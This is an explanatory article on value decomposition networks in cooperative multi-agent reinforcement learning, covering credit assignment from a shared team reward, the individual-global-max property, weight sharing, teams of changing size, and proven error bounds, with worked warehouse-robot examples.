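# Value decomposition for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how it handles a varying number of agents

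## Cooperative learning with one shared reward and many joint actions

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act well as a team. An agent is any program that picks actions, such as one that controls a warehouse robot, a unit in a computer game or a traffic light. At each step the team receives a single number, the team reward, which does not show which agent earned it. Value decomposition is a family of methods for learning from this shared reward. Each agent scores its own possible actions, and a formula combines the scores, in the simplest case by adding them, to estimate how well the team will do.

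Most research in the field assumes a fixed team size, but real teams gain and lose members, as when robots leave to charge or new vehicles join a fleet. One remedy is padding, in which the designer fixes the number of places in the team and fills the empty ones with dummy agents whose only action is to do nothing. Judging whether padding is sound and what drawbacks it has requires some vocabulary from single-agent learning.

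### Learning with one agent

For example, a warehouse might have ten robots, each with six actions: moving in one of four directions, using its gripper, or waiting. The team receives a reward of 1 for each parcel that reaches the loading dock.

The *state* is everything about the warehouse that affects what happens next, such as the position of every robot and parcel. An *observation* is the part of the state that one robot's sensors pick up, such as the two metres of aisle in front of it. Because an observation covers so little, it helps for a robot to remember its *history*, the record of its own past actions and observations, which might show that shelf 12 was empty a minute ago. A *policy* is a rule that turns a history into an action ("if there is a parcel ahead, grip it"). The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel that arrives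 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 times as much as one that arrives now.

Q-learning is the single-agent method underneath everything that follows. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derives all the value-based team methods in the textbook from some form of it. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(h,a)$ of the discounted reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and acts well from then on. After each step it sees a reward $r$ and a new history $h'$, and it corrects the estimate:

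$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\,\big]$$

The quantity $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a')$ is the *temporal-difference target*, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the robot earns a reward of 1, and the best action from its new position has an estimated value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.15.

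In all but small problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. It takes the history as input, usually through recurrent layers that carry a running summary from step to step, and outputs one value per action, so finding the maximum takes a single pass through the network. To keep training stable, the learner draws training samples from a replay buffer of past experience and computes targets with an older copy of the network.

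### From one agent to a team

The standard model for several agents is the *Markov game*. All agents act simultaneously, the state and the joint action (the list of all their actions) determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. For example, two rival firms play a Markov game when their robots share a warehouse and each firm earns money only for its own parcels. In the cooperative case, all agents receive the same reward.

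If each agent also sees only its own observations, the model becomes a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). The ten robots are an example because they share one parcel count, but each has its own view of the aisles and a policy that depends only on its own history.

Finding an optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential in the worst case. Consider a toy version of the warehouse in which each robot has six actions and only two possible observations, and an episode lasts three steps. Each robot can have seven different observation histories, so by Amato's counting formula it has 6⁷ = 279,936 deterministic policies. For ten robots, the number of joint policies is about 3 × 10⁵⁴.

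Learning methods estimate the *joint value*, $Q_{tot}$, instead of searching that space. The joint value is the expected discounted team reward after a given joint action in a given situation, and the learner looks for the joint action that maximizes it. Value decomposition exists to make this maximization manageable. Ten robots with six actions each have 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 joint actions, and an eleventh robot would raise the number to 362,797,056. The learner needs the maximum for every update during training, not only once the robots are at work, because it is part of the temporal-difference target. If the joint value were a sum of ten individual scores, one for each robot's action, the learner could choose each robot's best action separately and would need only 60 comparisons.

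### One learner for everyone

The most direct approach treats the team as a single agent. Amato shows that any single-agent method carries over if the joint action replaces the action and the list of all agents' histories replaces the history. Such a controller has the most information of any design, and in principle it can outperform teams whose members decide separately. But it needs every agent's observations at every step, so it depends on fast and reliable communication. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) also note in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the network's input grows linearly with the number of agents and its output grows exponentially.

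A single controller can avoid the exponential output by choosing actions in sequence. The multi-agent transformer, a design from 2022, picks actions one agent at a time, with each choice depending on those before it. This replaces the product of the action counts with their sum, which is 60 in the warehouse example. AlphaStar, the system that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, also used a single controller and chose the parts of each action in sequence. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, a robot cannot use this method if it cannot receive its teammates' choices.

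A central learner has another weakness, which can appear with only two agents. Suppose two robots share a narrow aisle and one learns to deliver parcels first. When the second robot tries something new, it mostly gets in the way, and the team reward drops. The learner then favours joint actions in which the second robot waits, and training settles on one busy robot and one idle one. Researchers call this the *lazy agent* problem. It persists because waiting really does earn more reward while the second robot is unskilled, so no individual update is mistaken. To escape it, the team would have to accept lower reward while that robot practises.

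### A separate learner for each agent

Independent Q-learning takes the opposite approach. Each robot runs its own Q-learning and treats the other nine as part of the environment. The robots don't need to communicate or maximize over joint actions. The drawback is that each robot still learns from the team's shared reward.

If a robot is waiting in a corner when a teammate delivers a parcel, it receives a reward of 1, and its update raises the value of waiting in corners. Rewards like this, which come from what teammates did, are called *spurious rewards*. If all ten robots deliver equally often, nine out of ten rewards in a robot's updates are for other robots' parcels. With enough data, and with teammates whose behaviour was fixed and did not depend on the robot's choices, these rewards would only be noise, adding the same amount on average to the value of each of its actions. Neither condition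 is guaranteed in training, and the noise grows with the size of the team.

Independent scores can also fail when they are accurate. Suppose two robots are trying to move a heavy crate that moves only if both push left or both push right. Each robot correctly scores left and right as equally good on average, so its scores don't help it match the other robot's choice. Amato gives the general form of this example and notes that the agents would need another way to coordinate.

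Hysteretic Q-learning partly addresses this problem. It uses a larger learning rate when an outcome is better than expected than when it is worse, so a good action's estimated value falls less when a teammate's exploration leads to a bad outcome. This reduces the blame an agent receives for its teammates' actions but not the credit, and it makes the agent overestimate actions whose good outcomes are due to chance. Plain independent Q-learning still performs well on a fair number of tasks and remains a serious baseline.

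### Two things called non-stationarity

Independent learners also face non-stationarity, a term that causes confusion in work on changing teams. A game is *stationary* if its rules for transitions and rewards depend on the state and the joint action but not on time. "Non-stationarity" can mean that the rules of the environment change over time. For example, a warehouse where an aisle closes at noon is non-stationary in this sense for any learner whose description of the state omits the closure. A warehouse where three robots leave at noon is also non-stationary if the state doesn't record which robots are present.

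In most of the multi-agent literature the word means something else, namely that teammates change their policies as they learn. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes down the transition probabilities as agent $i$ experiences them:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $T$ gives the environment's true rules, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $\pi_j$ is agent $j$'s policy. The left side changes whenever any $\pi_j$ changes, "even if the underlying environment is stationary", as Murphy writes. Suppose a crate lifts only when two robots grip it together. Early in training, the second robot grips it 20% of the time, so the first robot finds that gripping works 20% of the time. The crate's weight stays the same, but later the second robot grips it 90% of the time, which raises the first robot's success rate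 to 90%.

Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate the effect with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player starts to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts in turn, and the cycle may never end. The effect also makes the data in the replay buffer outdated, since stored experience reflects how teammates used to behave. Some early work on independent deep Q-learning disabled replay because results were better without it.

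In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) read the list of present agents from the state and give each absent agent a single "Do Nothing" action. This padding turns a game with changing membership into one with a fixed set of players. It addresses changes in the rules only when they come from membership. The agents that are present still keep learning, so each one faces others whose behavior changes.

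### Training together, acting apart

*Centralised training with decentralised execution* is the usual compromise. The robots train in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to every robot's history and action, and perhaps the full state. With this information, the algorithm can distinguish a change in a teammate's behaviour from a change in the crate. After training, each robot keeps only its own policy and acts on its own history.

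Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the idea and traces it to the economics of team decisions in the 1950s. If every robot could see the full state, each could simply work out the best joint action and carry out its own part. Ten robots that each see only part of the state cannot do this, so training has to produce individual policies that work together without further communication between the robots.

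The two main families of methods are value decomposition and methods that train a separate policy network for each agent, guided by a central "critic", a network that estimates the joint value. Murphy presents centralised training as a way to improve on independent learning. Amato is more reserved, and reports that for methods with critics, the central and independent versions are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often similar in practice, though the central one is sometimes worse. This does not settle whether central information helps in value decomposition, because the finding rests on a property of policy gradients, and independent Q-learning has no comparable guarantee of converging.

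### Earlier ways to split a value

Building a large value out of small ones is a much older idea than deep learning. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split a single agent into subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent reports its Q-values for each possible action to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. They found that the result is globally optimal if the subagents learn with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next. The result is not globally optimal with ordinary Q-learning, because each subagent's target uses the next action that subagent rates highest, and the arbitrator may well choose another.

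*Coordination graphs*, from the early 2000s, write the joint value as a sum of terms that each involve a few agents. If the ten robots stand in a line and only neighbours interact, nine tables of 36 entries each replace one table of 60 million joint actions, and an algorithm can find the exact maximum by eliminating one robot at a time. But someone has to supply or learn the graph, and in the versions that pass messages, neighbours must communicate while they act. *Difference rewards* address credit directly by giving each agent the team reward minus what the team would have earned had that agent taken a default action instead, so the robot waiting in the corner gets 0 for its colleague's parcel. To compute this, the designer must be able to work out what would have happened under the default action.

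The value decomposition network (VDN), introduced in 2017, adds up one score per agent and trains all the scores together so that their sum fits a target computed from the team reward. It needs no separate reward functions, graph or counterfactual calculation. Because the split between agents is learned rather than specified beforehand, the individual scores are, as Amato stresses, utilities, which rank an agent's actions and need not predict any particular reward.

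## How a value decomposition network learns and how its agents act

A value decomposition network consists of one small neural network per agent and a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that a team's joint value is approximately a sum of functions, each of which depends on a single agent's history and action:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

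Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of all agents' histories, $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, and $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s utility.

The argument for this form starts from a team reward that is a sum, such as robot 1's deliveries plus robot 2's deliveries. The expected discounted reward then splits exactly into a part for each robot. Each part can still depend on what all the robots do, because robot 1 delivers less if robot 2 blocks its aisle. VDN approximates each part with a function of that robot's own history and action. Sunehag and colleagues expect this to work reasonably well when a robot's own observations and actions carry most of the information about its future deliveries. Memory also helps, because a robot can take into account that it recently saw a teammate enter the aisle.

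### From an observation to an action

In the original design, an agent sees a window of 5 × 5 squares in three colour channels, or 75 numbers. A linear layer compresses these to 32, and a recurrent layer of 32 units (an LSTM) combines them with its running summary of earlier steps. The last layer outputs one number for how good the situation is and one number per action for how much better or worse that action is than the others. Adding the two gives the action's utility. The sum that combines the agents' utilities has no weights to learn.

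An agent doesn't need the sum to act. Each warehouse robot feeds its latest observation into its network, which outputs six utilities, and takes the action with the highest one. During training, it instead picks a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$, so that it keeps trying actions it currently rates as poor. The robots make these random draws separately, so the more robots there are, the more likely it is that at least one draws a random action in a given step. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten robots, all ten follow their utilities in only about 35% of steps. Once training ends, the designer discards the sum and turns off the random actions.

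### One training step

The team plays an episode and stores every agent's observations and actions, along with the team rewards, in the replay buffer. Later the learner draws an episode from the buffer. In Amato's version of the algorithm, it goes through the episode from the first step because each recurrent layer has to rebuild its summary of the past before the utilities computed from it are meaningful.

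At each step of the replay, every agent's network outputs utilities for all its actions, and the learner picks out the utility of the action that the agent actually took, which may have been a random one. The sum of these chosen utilities is the network's current estimate of the joint value. To get the target, the learner looks one step ahead. It takes each agent's highest utility there, using the older copy of the networks, adds up these maxima, discounts the total and adds the team reward. The loss is the squared difference:

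$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(y - \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \sum_{i} \max_{a_i'} Q_i^{-}(h_i',a_i')$$

The minus sign on $Q_i^-$ marks the older copy, which the learner refreshes every so often. In pseudocode:

```
draw a stored episode
reset every agent's recurrent summary
for each step t of the episode:
    for each agent i:
        q[i]    = utility of the action i took at t     (current network)
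        best[i] = i's highest utility at t+1            (older copy)
    y     = r + gamma * sum(best)    # y = r at the final step
    error = y - sum(q)
    for each agent i:
        adjust network i to move q[i] in the direction of error
```

The team reward $r$ enters once, for the whole team, and no line of the code divides it among the agents. The division happens through the gradient. If $\delta$ is the error and $\theta_i$ the weights of agent $i$'s network, then

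$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\delta\,\frac{\partial Q_i(h_i,a_i)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The factor $\partial Q_i / \partial \theta_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own network and history, and the factor $\delta$ is the same for every agent. *Privacy-Engineered Value Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2023) uses this structure to train VDN without pooling data. Each agent keeps its observations and network private, and the agents compute the shared total through encrypted messages. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) also removes the exact total. Each agent instead averages its error with those of the neighbours it can reach, which gives it a rough estimate of the team's error.

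### A two-agent example

Suppose two agents have two actions each. At the current step, agent 1's utilities are 3 and 1, and agent 2's are 0 and 2. The sum assigns these joint values:

| | Agent 2: first action (0) | Agent 2: second action (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first action (3)** | 3 | 5 |
| **Agent 1: second action (1)** | 1 | 3 |

Agent 1 prefers its first action and agent 2 prefers its second. Each chooses without using the other's values, and together they get a joint value of 5, the largest in the table. If agent 2 switches to its first action, the joint value drops by 2, whatever agent 1 does. In any such sum, the effect of one agent's switch doesn't depend on what the others do. This lets agents maximize the sum by choosing separately, but it also makes a sum fit badly when one agent's best action depends on another's, as with a crate that moves only if two robots push the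 same way.

Now the agents take their preferred actions, and the team receives a reward of 4. At the next step, agent 1's highest utility is 2 and agent 2's is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 4 + 0.9 × (2 + 1) = 6.7. The estimate was 5, so the error is 1.7. If the agents keep their utilities in tables and use a learning rate of 0.1, each adds 0.17 to the utility of the action it took. Agent 1's goes from 3 to 3.17 and agent 2's from 2 to 2.17.

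The joint value of this pair of actions has risen to 5.34, an increase twice as large as that of either utility. With ten agents and the same learning rate, the sum would have moved by the full 1.7 and reached the target, and with twenty it would have overshot by 1.7. When the utilities are stored in a table, the team's effective learning rate therefore grows with the number of agents whose utilities the learner updates. The effect is less direct in a neural network, where optimisers such as Adam, which Sunehag and colleagues used, rescale each step.

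The update also changed two table entries that the agents didn't try. Both rose from 3 to 3.17, because each shares one action with the pair that earned the reward. With the ten warehouse robots, a single experience changes the estimated values of 50,700,551 of the 60,466,176 joint actions, because that many share at least one robot's action with the joint action taken. A learner with a separate entry for each joint action would update only one. Most of VDN's data efficiency comes from spreading each update this way. Its mistakes do too, because VDN spreads the update even when the reward depended on a particular combination of actions.

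### How a shared error leads to separate credit

Every agent receives the same error, so it may seem odd that VDN copes better than independent Q-learning with rewards that teammates earned. *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, explains the difference by regrouping the terms of the error from the point of view of one agent:

$$\delta = \Big[\,r + \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\gamma\, q_j' - q_j\big)\Big] + \gamma\, q_i' - q_i$$

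Here $q_i$ is the utility of the action that agent $i$ took, and $q_i'$ is its highest utility at the next step, computed with the older copy of its network. The terms outside the brackets are the same as in the ordinary Q-learning error for agent $i$. The bracketed expression is the reward that agent $i$ in effect learns from, the team reward plus a correction computed from its teammates' utilities. In the example, agent 1's corrected reward is 4 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = 2.9, and agent 2's is 4 + 0.9 × 2 − 3 = 2.8. Two independent learners with the same utilities would both use the full team reward of 4, so their errors would be 2.8 and 2.9 instead of 1.7.

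The correction can completely remove a spurious reward, such as the reward of 1 that the robot waiting in a corner receives when a teammate delivers a parcel. If the teammate's utility for delivering already exceeds its discounted best utility at the next step by 1, the correction is −1 and the waiting robot learns from a reward of 0, as it would with difference rewards.

Early in training, the teammate's utility doesn't yet predict the parcel, so the waiting robot gets undeserved credit, which later training removes. Suppose every episode lasts one step and looks the same to both robots. Robot 1 delivers in half the episodes and waits in the other half, robot 2 always waits, and all utilities start at 0. The first delivery raises robot 1's utility for delivering and robot 2's utility for waiting by the same amount. In the next episode in which both wait, the estimate is too high, so the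 error is negative and both utilities for waiting fall.

With small steps, the utilities settle at 2/3 for robot 1 delivering, −1/3 for robot 1 waiting and 1/3 for robot 2 waiting. They correctly sum to 1 when robot 1 delivers and 0 when it doesn't. The gap between robot 1's two utilities is 1, the reward for a parcel. The learner can find this gap because robot 1 sometimes delivers and sometimes waits while robot 2 does the same thing throughout. If robot 2 had always gripped when robot 1 delivered and always waited when it didn't, the learner couldn't have told from the data whose action earned the reward.

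### Why separate choices find the best joint action

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave a name to the property that lets agents choose separately. Utilities satisfy *individual-global-max* (IGM) for a joint value at a joint history $\mathbf{h}$ if

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \ldots,\ \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(h_N,a_N)\Big)$$

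where $\arg\max$ means the action that gives the highest value. Put simply, the agents' separately best actions, taken together, are the best joint action.

For a sum, the proof takes a few lines. Fix the histories. The term $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ depends on agent $i$'s action and on nobody else's, and it can't exceed agent $i$'s highest utility. Adding up these $N$ inequalities gives, for every joint action,

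$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) \le \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i,a_i')$$

So no joint action has a higher value than the sum of the agents' separate maxima. The joint action in which every agent takes its own best action reaches that bound, so it is the best one. The maximum joint value is therefore the sum of the agents' separate maxima, which lets the learner compute the target one agent at a time.

If any agent takes an action below its own maximum, its inequality is strict and the total falls short of the bound. The best joint actions are therefore exactly the combinations of individually best actions, even when there are ties. If agent 1's utilities were 3 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, two joint actions would tie at the maximum total of 5, and agent 1 could choose either of its actions at random without telling agent 2.

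Ties matter more when the joint value isn't a sum, and published definitions of IGM treat ties differently. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the set of best joint actions to equal the set of all combinations of individually best actions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) requires only that every such combination be a best joint action.

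The crate example shows how the two definitions differ. The joint action is worth 1 if both robots push left or both push right, and 0 if they push in different directions. No utilities can satisfy the stricter definition, because if left and right were both best for each robot, pushing in different directions would also have to be best. Utilities that rank left above right for both robots satisfy the looser definition. The looser definition is enough for running a team, since the robots only need to agree on one good joint action. The distinction rarely comes up in practice. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, another 2024 paper, assumes a unique best joint action in its proofs, on the grounds that a tiny perturbation breaks any tie and neural networks seldom produce exact ties.

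With $N$ agents and $m$ actions each, searching each agent's actions separately means checking $N \times m$ utilities instead of $m^N$ joint actions. For ten robots with six actions each, computing the targets for a stored episode of 100 steps means checking 6,000 utilities instead of about six billion joint actions.

IGM guarantees that the robots will find the joint action with the highest learned joint value, $Q_{tot}$. If the sum fits the true values so badly that the wrong action has the highest $Q_{tot}$, the robots will choose that action. Son and colleagues list additivity as a sufficient condition for IGM, but other mixing functions satisfy it too.

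### Why a utility is not a value

In the delivery example, robot 2 learned a utility of 1/3 for standing still, although it contributed nothing. Delivering a parcel earned a reward of 1 but had a utility of 2/3. Training can work correctly and still produce these values, because the loss depends only on the sum of the utilities, and many sets of utilities have the same sum.

Take the two agents from the table again and add 10 to both of agent 1's utilities, making them 13 and 11. Subtract 10 from both of agent 2's, making them −10 and −8. The joint values are still 3, 5, 1 and 3, and each agent still prefers the same action. No amount of data about the team reward could tell the two versions apart. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the general form. Under their assumptions about the data and the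 observations, each round of fitting determines the joint value uniquely, but it determines the utilities only up to an extra term $w_i$ for each agent. The term can depend on what the agent observes but not on its action, and the terms must cancel across the team:

$$\sum_{i} w_i = 0$$

Baisero and colleagues therefore describe a utility as only an ordering over actions. When the joint value is a sum of utilities, the gap between an agent's utilities for two actions also matters, because it equals the change in joint value when the agent switches between them. The overall level of an agent's utilities has no fixed meaning. If robot 4's utilities average 12 and robot 7's average 3, a fleet operator can't conclude that robot 4 contributes more. A robot that does nothing also won't necessarily have a utility of zero.

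The levels of the agents' utilities can sometimes be interpreted. When Sunehag and colleagues plotted the utilities of two trained agents in a fetching game, each agent's curve mostly rose before that agent's own pick-ups and drop-offs. But the loss didn't require this, so other networks trained with the same method may not show it.

### One network for every agent

So far each agent has had its own network. With *weight sharing*, all agents instead use copies of the same network and differ only in what they feed into it. In *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) write VDN in this form, with a single function $Q$ in place of $Q_1$ to $Q_N$. The learner runs the network once per agent, sums the results as before, and adds the agents' gradients into one update. With ten robots, the shared network learns from ten histories per step, whereas separate networks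 would each learn from one. Varela and colleagues note that sharing makes learning more sample-efficient on many tasks. Sharing requires the agents to have the same kinds of observations and actions.

Weight sharing leads to a property that Sunehag and colleagues call *agent invariance*. A joint policy $\pi$ is agent invariant if, for every permutation $p$ of the agents,

$$\pi(p(\mathbf{h})) = p(\pi(\mathbf{h}))$$

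A robot's action depends on what it has seen and done, not on its number in the list, so two robots that swap histories also swap actions. The joint value is a sum, so it also stays the same however the designer numbers the robots.

Agent invariance helps against the lazy agent problem. A shared network can't learn to make robot 1 deliver and robot 2 wait based on their identities. Whatever it learns about delivering from robot 1's experience is immediately available to robot 2.

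The same property is a problem when agents need to behave differently. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle, with identical views and histories, will both back up or both push forward. To prevent this, the designer can add an identity to each observation, usually as a *one-hot* vector. For ten robots, this is a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the robot's own position and 0 elsewhere. The network can then learn a different behaviour for each identity while still sharing everything else. Sunehag and colleagues call the result *conditionally* agent invariant, because two agents follow the same policy only if they have the same identity. In their experiments, sharing helped in some games and hurt in one where the same object was worth ten times as much to one player as to the other.

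The choice between these designs matters more when the team's membership changes. Suppose a warehouse has ten slots, a new arrival takes the lowest free one, and on most days four robots are at work. If every slot has its own network, the network for slot 9 gets almost no training data. The first robot to land there on a busy day acts on utilities close to their random starting values, even if the same robot worked competently in slot 2 the day before. A shared network without identities avoids this problem because a robot with a given history acts the same way in any slot. It can also run an eleventh robot without new weights, although it may not act well in a warehouse more crowded than the one it trained in.

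One-hot slot identities partly reintroduce the problem. The input weights for position 9 get almost no training, so the network's output for a robot in that slot is partly arbitrary. One remedy is to assign arriving robots to random slots during training, so every position gets data. Another is to make the identity describe the robot instead of the slot, for example as a forklift or a picker, so the label stays with the robot when its slot changes.

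## What has been proved about sums of utilities

When each agent chooses the action that maximises its own utility, the team always maximises the learned sum. How well the team then acts depends on how closely that sum matches the true joint value. The two can match exactly if the team reward is a sum of per-agent rewards and each agent's future depends only on its own situation and actions. Two robots that work in separate warehouses and are rewarded for their combined parcel count meet both conditions. The expected total is the sum of the expected counts from each warehouse, and neither robot can affect the other's count.

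### Where the equality becomes an approximation

The derivation by Sunehag and colleagues begins with a team reward that is the sum of two parts, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each of which depends only on one agent's own observation and action. For a fixed joint policy $\pi$, the joint value splits into two parts as well, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_1 \,\Big|\, s,\mathbf{a}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_2 \,\Big|\, s,\mathbf{a}\Big] = \bar{Q}_1^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \bar{Q}_2^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})$$

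Each part still depends on the full state and on both actions, so robot 1 can't evaluate its part alone. The next step cuts each part down to one agent's history and action:

$$\bar{Q}_1^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \bar{Q}_2^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx \tilde{Q}_1(h_1,a_1) + \tilde{Q}_2(h_2,a_2)$$

Here the equality becomes an approximation. If the robots work in separate warehouses, the cut introduces no error, provided that each robot's history contains enough information about its own warehouse. The same is true of the optimal joint value, because the best joint policy then consists of each robot's own best policy.

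In a shared warehouse, whether a sum of utilities can be exact depends on how the robots interfere with each other. Suppose robot 1 delivers three fewer parcels when robot 2 enters the north aisle. If this happens whichever route robot 1 takes, training can subtract 3 from robot 2's utility for entering, and the sum is still exact. If it happens only when robot 1 also uses the north aisle, no sum is exact, because robot 2's utility for entering can't depend on robot 1's route.

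### Agents that interact and still have an exact sum

Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, found a weaker condition than full independence. They fix the policy and assume that each agent observes its own reward, which depends only on its own state and action. Let $P_{AB}$ be the matrix of probabilities that two agents move from one combination of states and actions to the next. The agents are *separable* if

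$$P_{AB} = \sum_j x_j \, P_A^{(j)} \otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1$$

Each term describes two agents that move independently, agent A by the probabilities in $P_A^{(j)}$ and agent B by those in $P_B^{(j)}$. The weights $x_j$ can be negative. Chen and Peng prove that for separable agents the joint value is exactly a sum of two individual values, and that each agent can learn its own value from its own data.

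The paper's example is a ride-hailing platform that flips a fair coin to decide which of two drivers gets each order. The drivers are not independent, since exactly one of them gets the order. But driver A's chance is one half wherever driver B is, so A's position is enough to forecast A's earnings. In the proof, B's probabilities add up to 1 in every term and drop out of the calculation of A's future rewards. If the platform sent the nearer driver instead, A's chance would depend on B's position and the agents would no longer be separable.

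Chen and Peng also prove a converse. If two individual values, each built from one agent's own rewards, add up to the joint value for every possible choice of rewards, then the agents are separable. The condition has to cover every choice because when all rewards are zero, the sum is exact for any agents. The converse doesn't carry over to VDN, which trains the utilities together on the team reward, so each utility can reflect both agents' rewards. Chen and Peng give an example of agents that aren't separable but whose joint value is an exact sum of such utilities.

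For agents that aren't separable, they bound the error. Let $E$ be the distance from $P_{AB}$ to the nearest separable matrix, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event one step ahead. If the agents' rewards never exceed $r_A$ and $r_B$ in size, the sum of the individually learned values misses the joint value by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A + r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With rewards of at most 1 each, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $E = 0.01$, the bound is 7.2, and the joint value can't exceed 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 792, which is uninformative because the joint value can't exceed 200. For tasks with long horizons, the bound is useful only if the agents hardly interact.

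Many dispatch systems use an *index policy*, which scores each agent and activates those with the highest scores. Chen and Peng prove that under such policies the total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents. A fleet a hundred times as large might earn about a hundred times as much, while the error bound grows only tenfold.

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives a related bound for networked agents that seek a high long-run average reward. The bound on the error in the summed values is found by adding three terms for each agent. The first term comes from ignoring distant agents and shrinks geometrically as the neighbourhood grows. The second comes from the limits of the function that represents the values, and the third from incomplete learning. This bound also applies to evaluating a fixed policy, whereas VDN changes its policy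 as it learns.

If VDN's sum is inexact, the team may choose a joint action that earns less than the best one. Lee, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow*, assume that the joint value is a sum plus an interaction term of size at most $\delta$. Under that assumption, a team that maximises the sum loses at most $2\delta$ compared with the best joint action, because the sum can undervalue the best joint action by at most $\delta$ and overvalue the chosen one by at most $\delta$. They study a method that gradually moves each agent's sampled actions towards higher utility. They prove that part of its shortfall vanishes as the process converges, while the rest is proportional to the violation of IGM and remains even after convergence.

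### The sum that fits best

These bounds don't determine which sum VDN will learn when no sum is exact. Wang and colleagues work this out for an idealised version of VDN called *fitted Q-iteration*. In each round, the learner computes a target $y$ for every joint action from the previous round's estimates, then chooses the utilities whose sum has the smallest average squared error on the data.

They make two assumptions. The agents in the data chose their actions independently of one another and had some chance of taking every action, and each agent's observation reveals the full state. In the simplest case, in which all $N$ agents see the state $s$ itself, the new utilities are

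$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s,a_i\big] - \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[y \mid s\big] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_i w_i(s) = 0$$

An agent's utility for an action is the average target when it takes that action, minus $(N-1)/N$ of the overall average, plus a constant. These constants sum to zero across the team.

Wang and colleagues prove this with matrix algebra, but there is a shorter argument. At the best fit, the errors must average zero over the cases where agent $i$ takes a given action, since otherwise changing that action's utility would reduce the squared error. Because the teammates choose independently, the average sum of their utilities is the same whatever agent $i$ does. So agent $i$'s utility for each action is the average target for that action plus a constant. For the sum of utilities to have the same average as the targets, the agents' constants must add up to $-(N-1)$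 times the overall average target.

The formula works as a rule for assigning credit. The first term measures how the team does when agent $i$ takes the action and its teammates behave as they did in the data. The second subtracts most of what the team gets on average. Difference rewards make a similar comparison but subtract the whole baseline. If the target for ten robots is 1 whatever they do, the formula gives each robot a utility of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and these add up to the correct total of 1. Subtracting the whole average would give each robot 0, so the sum would be too low when the learner used it in the next round's targets. In 2023, Sunehag and colleagues described VDN in similar terms, as crediting agents according to how well their states and actions predict the team's return.

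In the earlier delivery example, robot 1 delivered a parcel in half the episodes and robot 2 always waited. Without the constants $w_i$, the formula gives 3/4 for robot 1 delivering, −1/4 for robot 1 waiting and 1/4 for robot 2 waiting. Small-step training gave 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. Robot 1's utilities are 1/12 lower in the trained solution and robot 2's is 1/12 higher, so the sums are the same.

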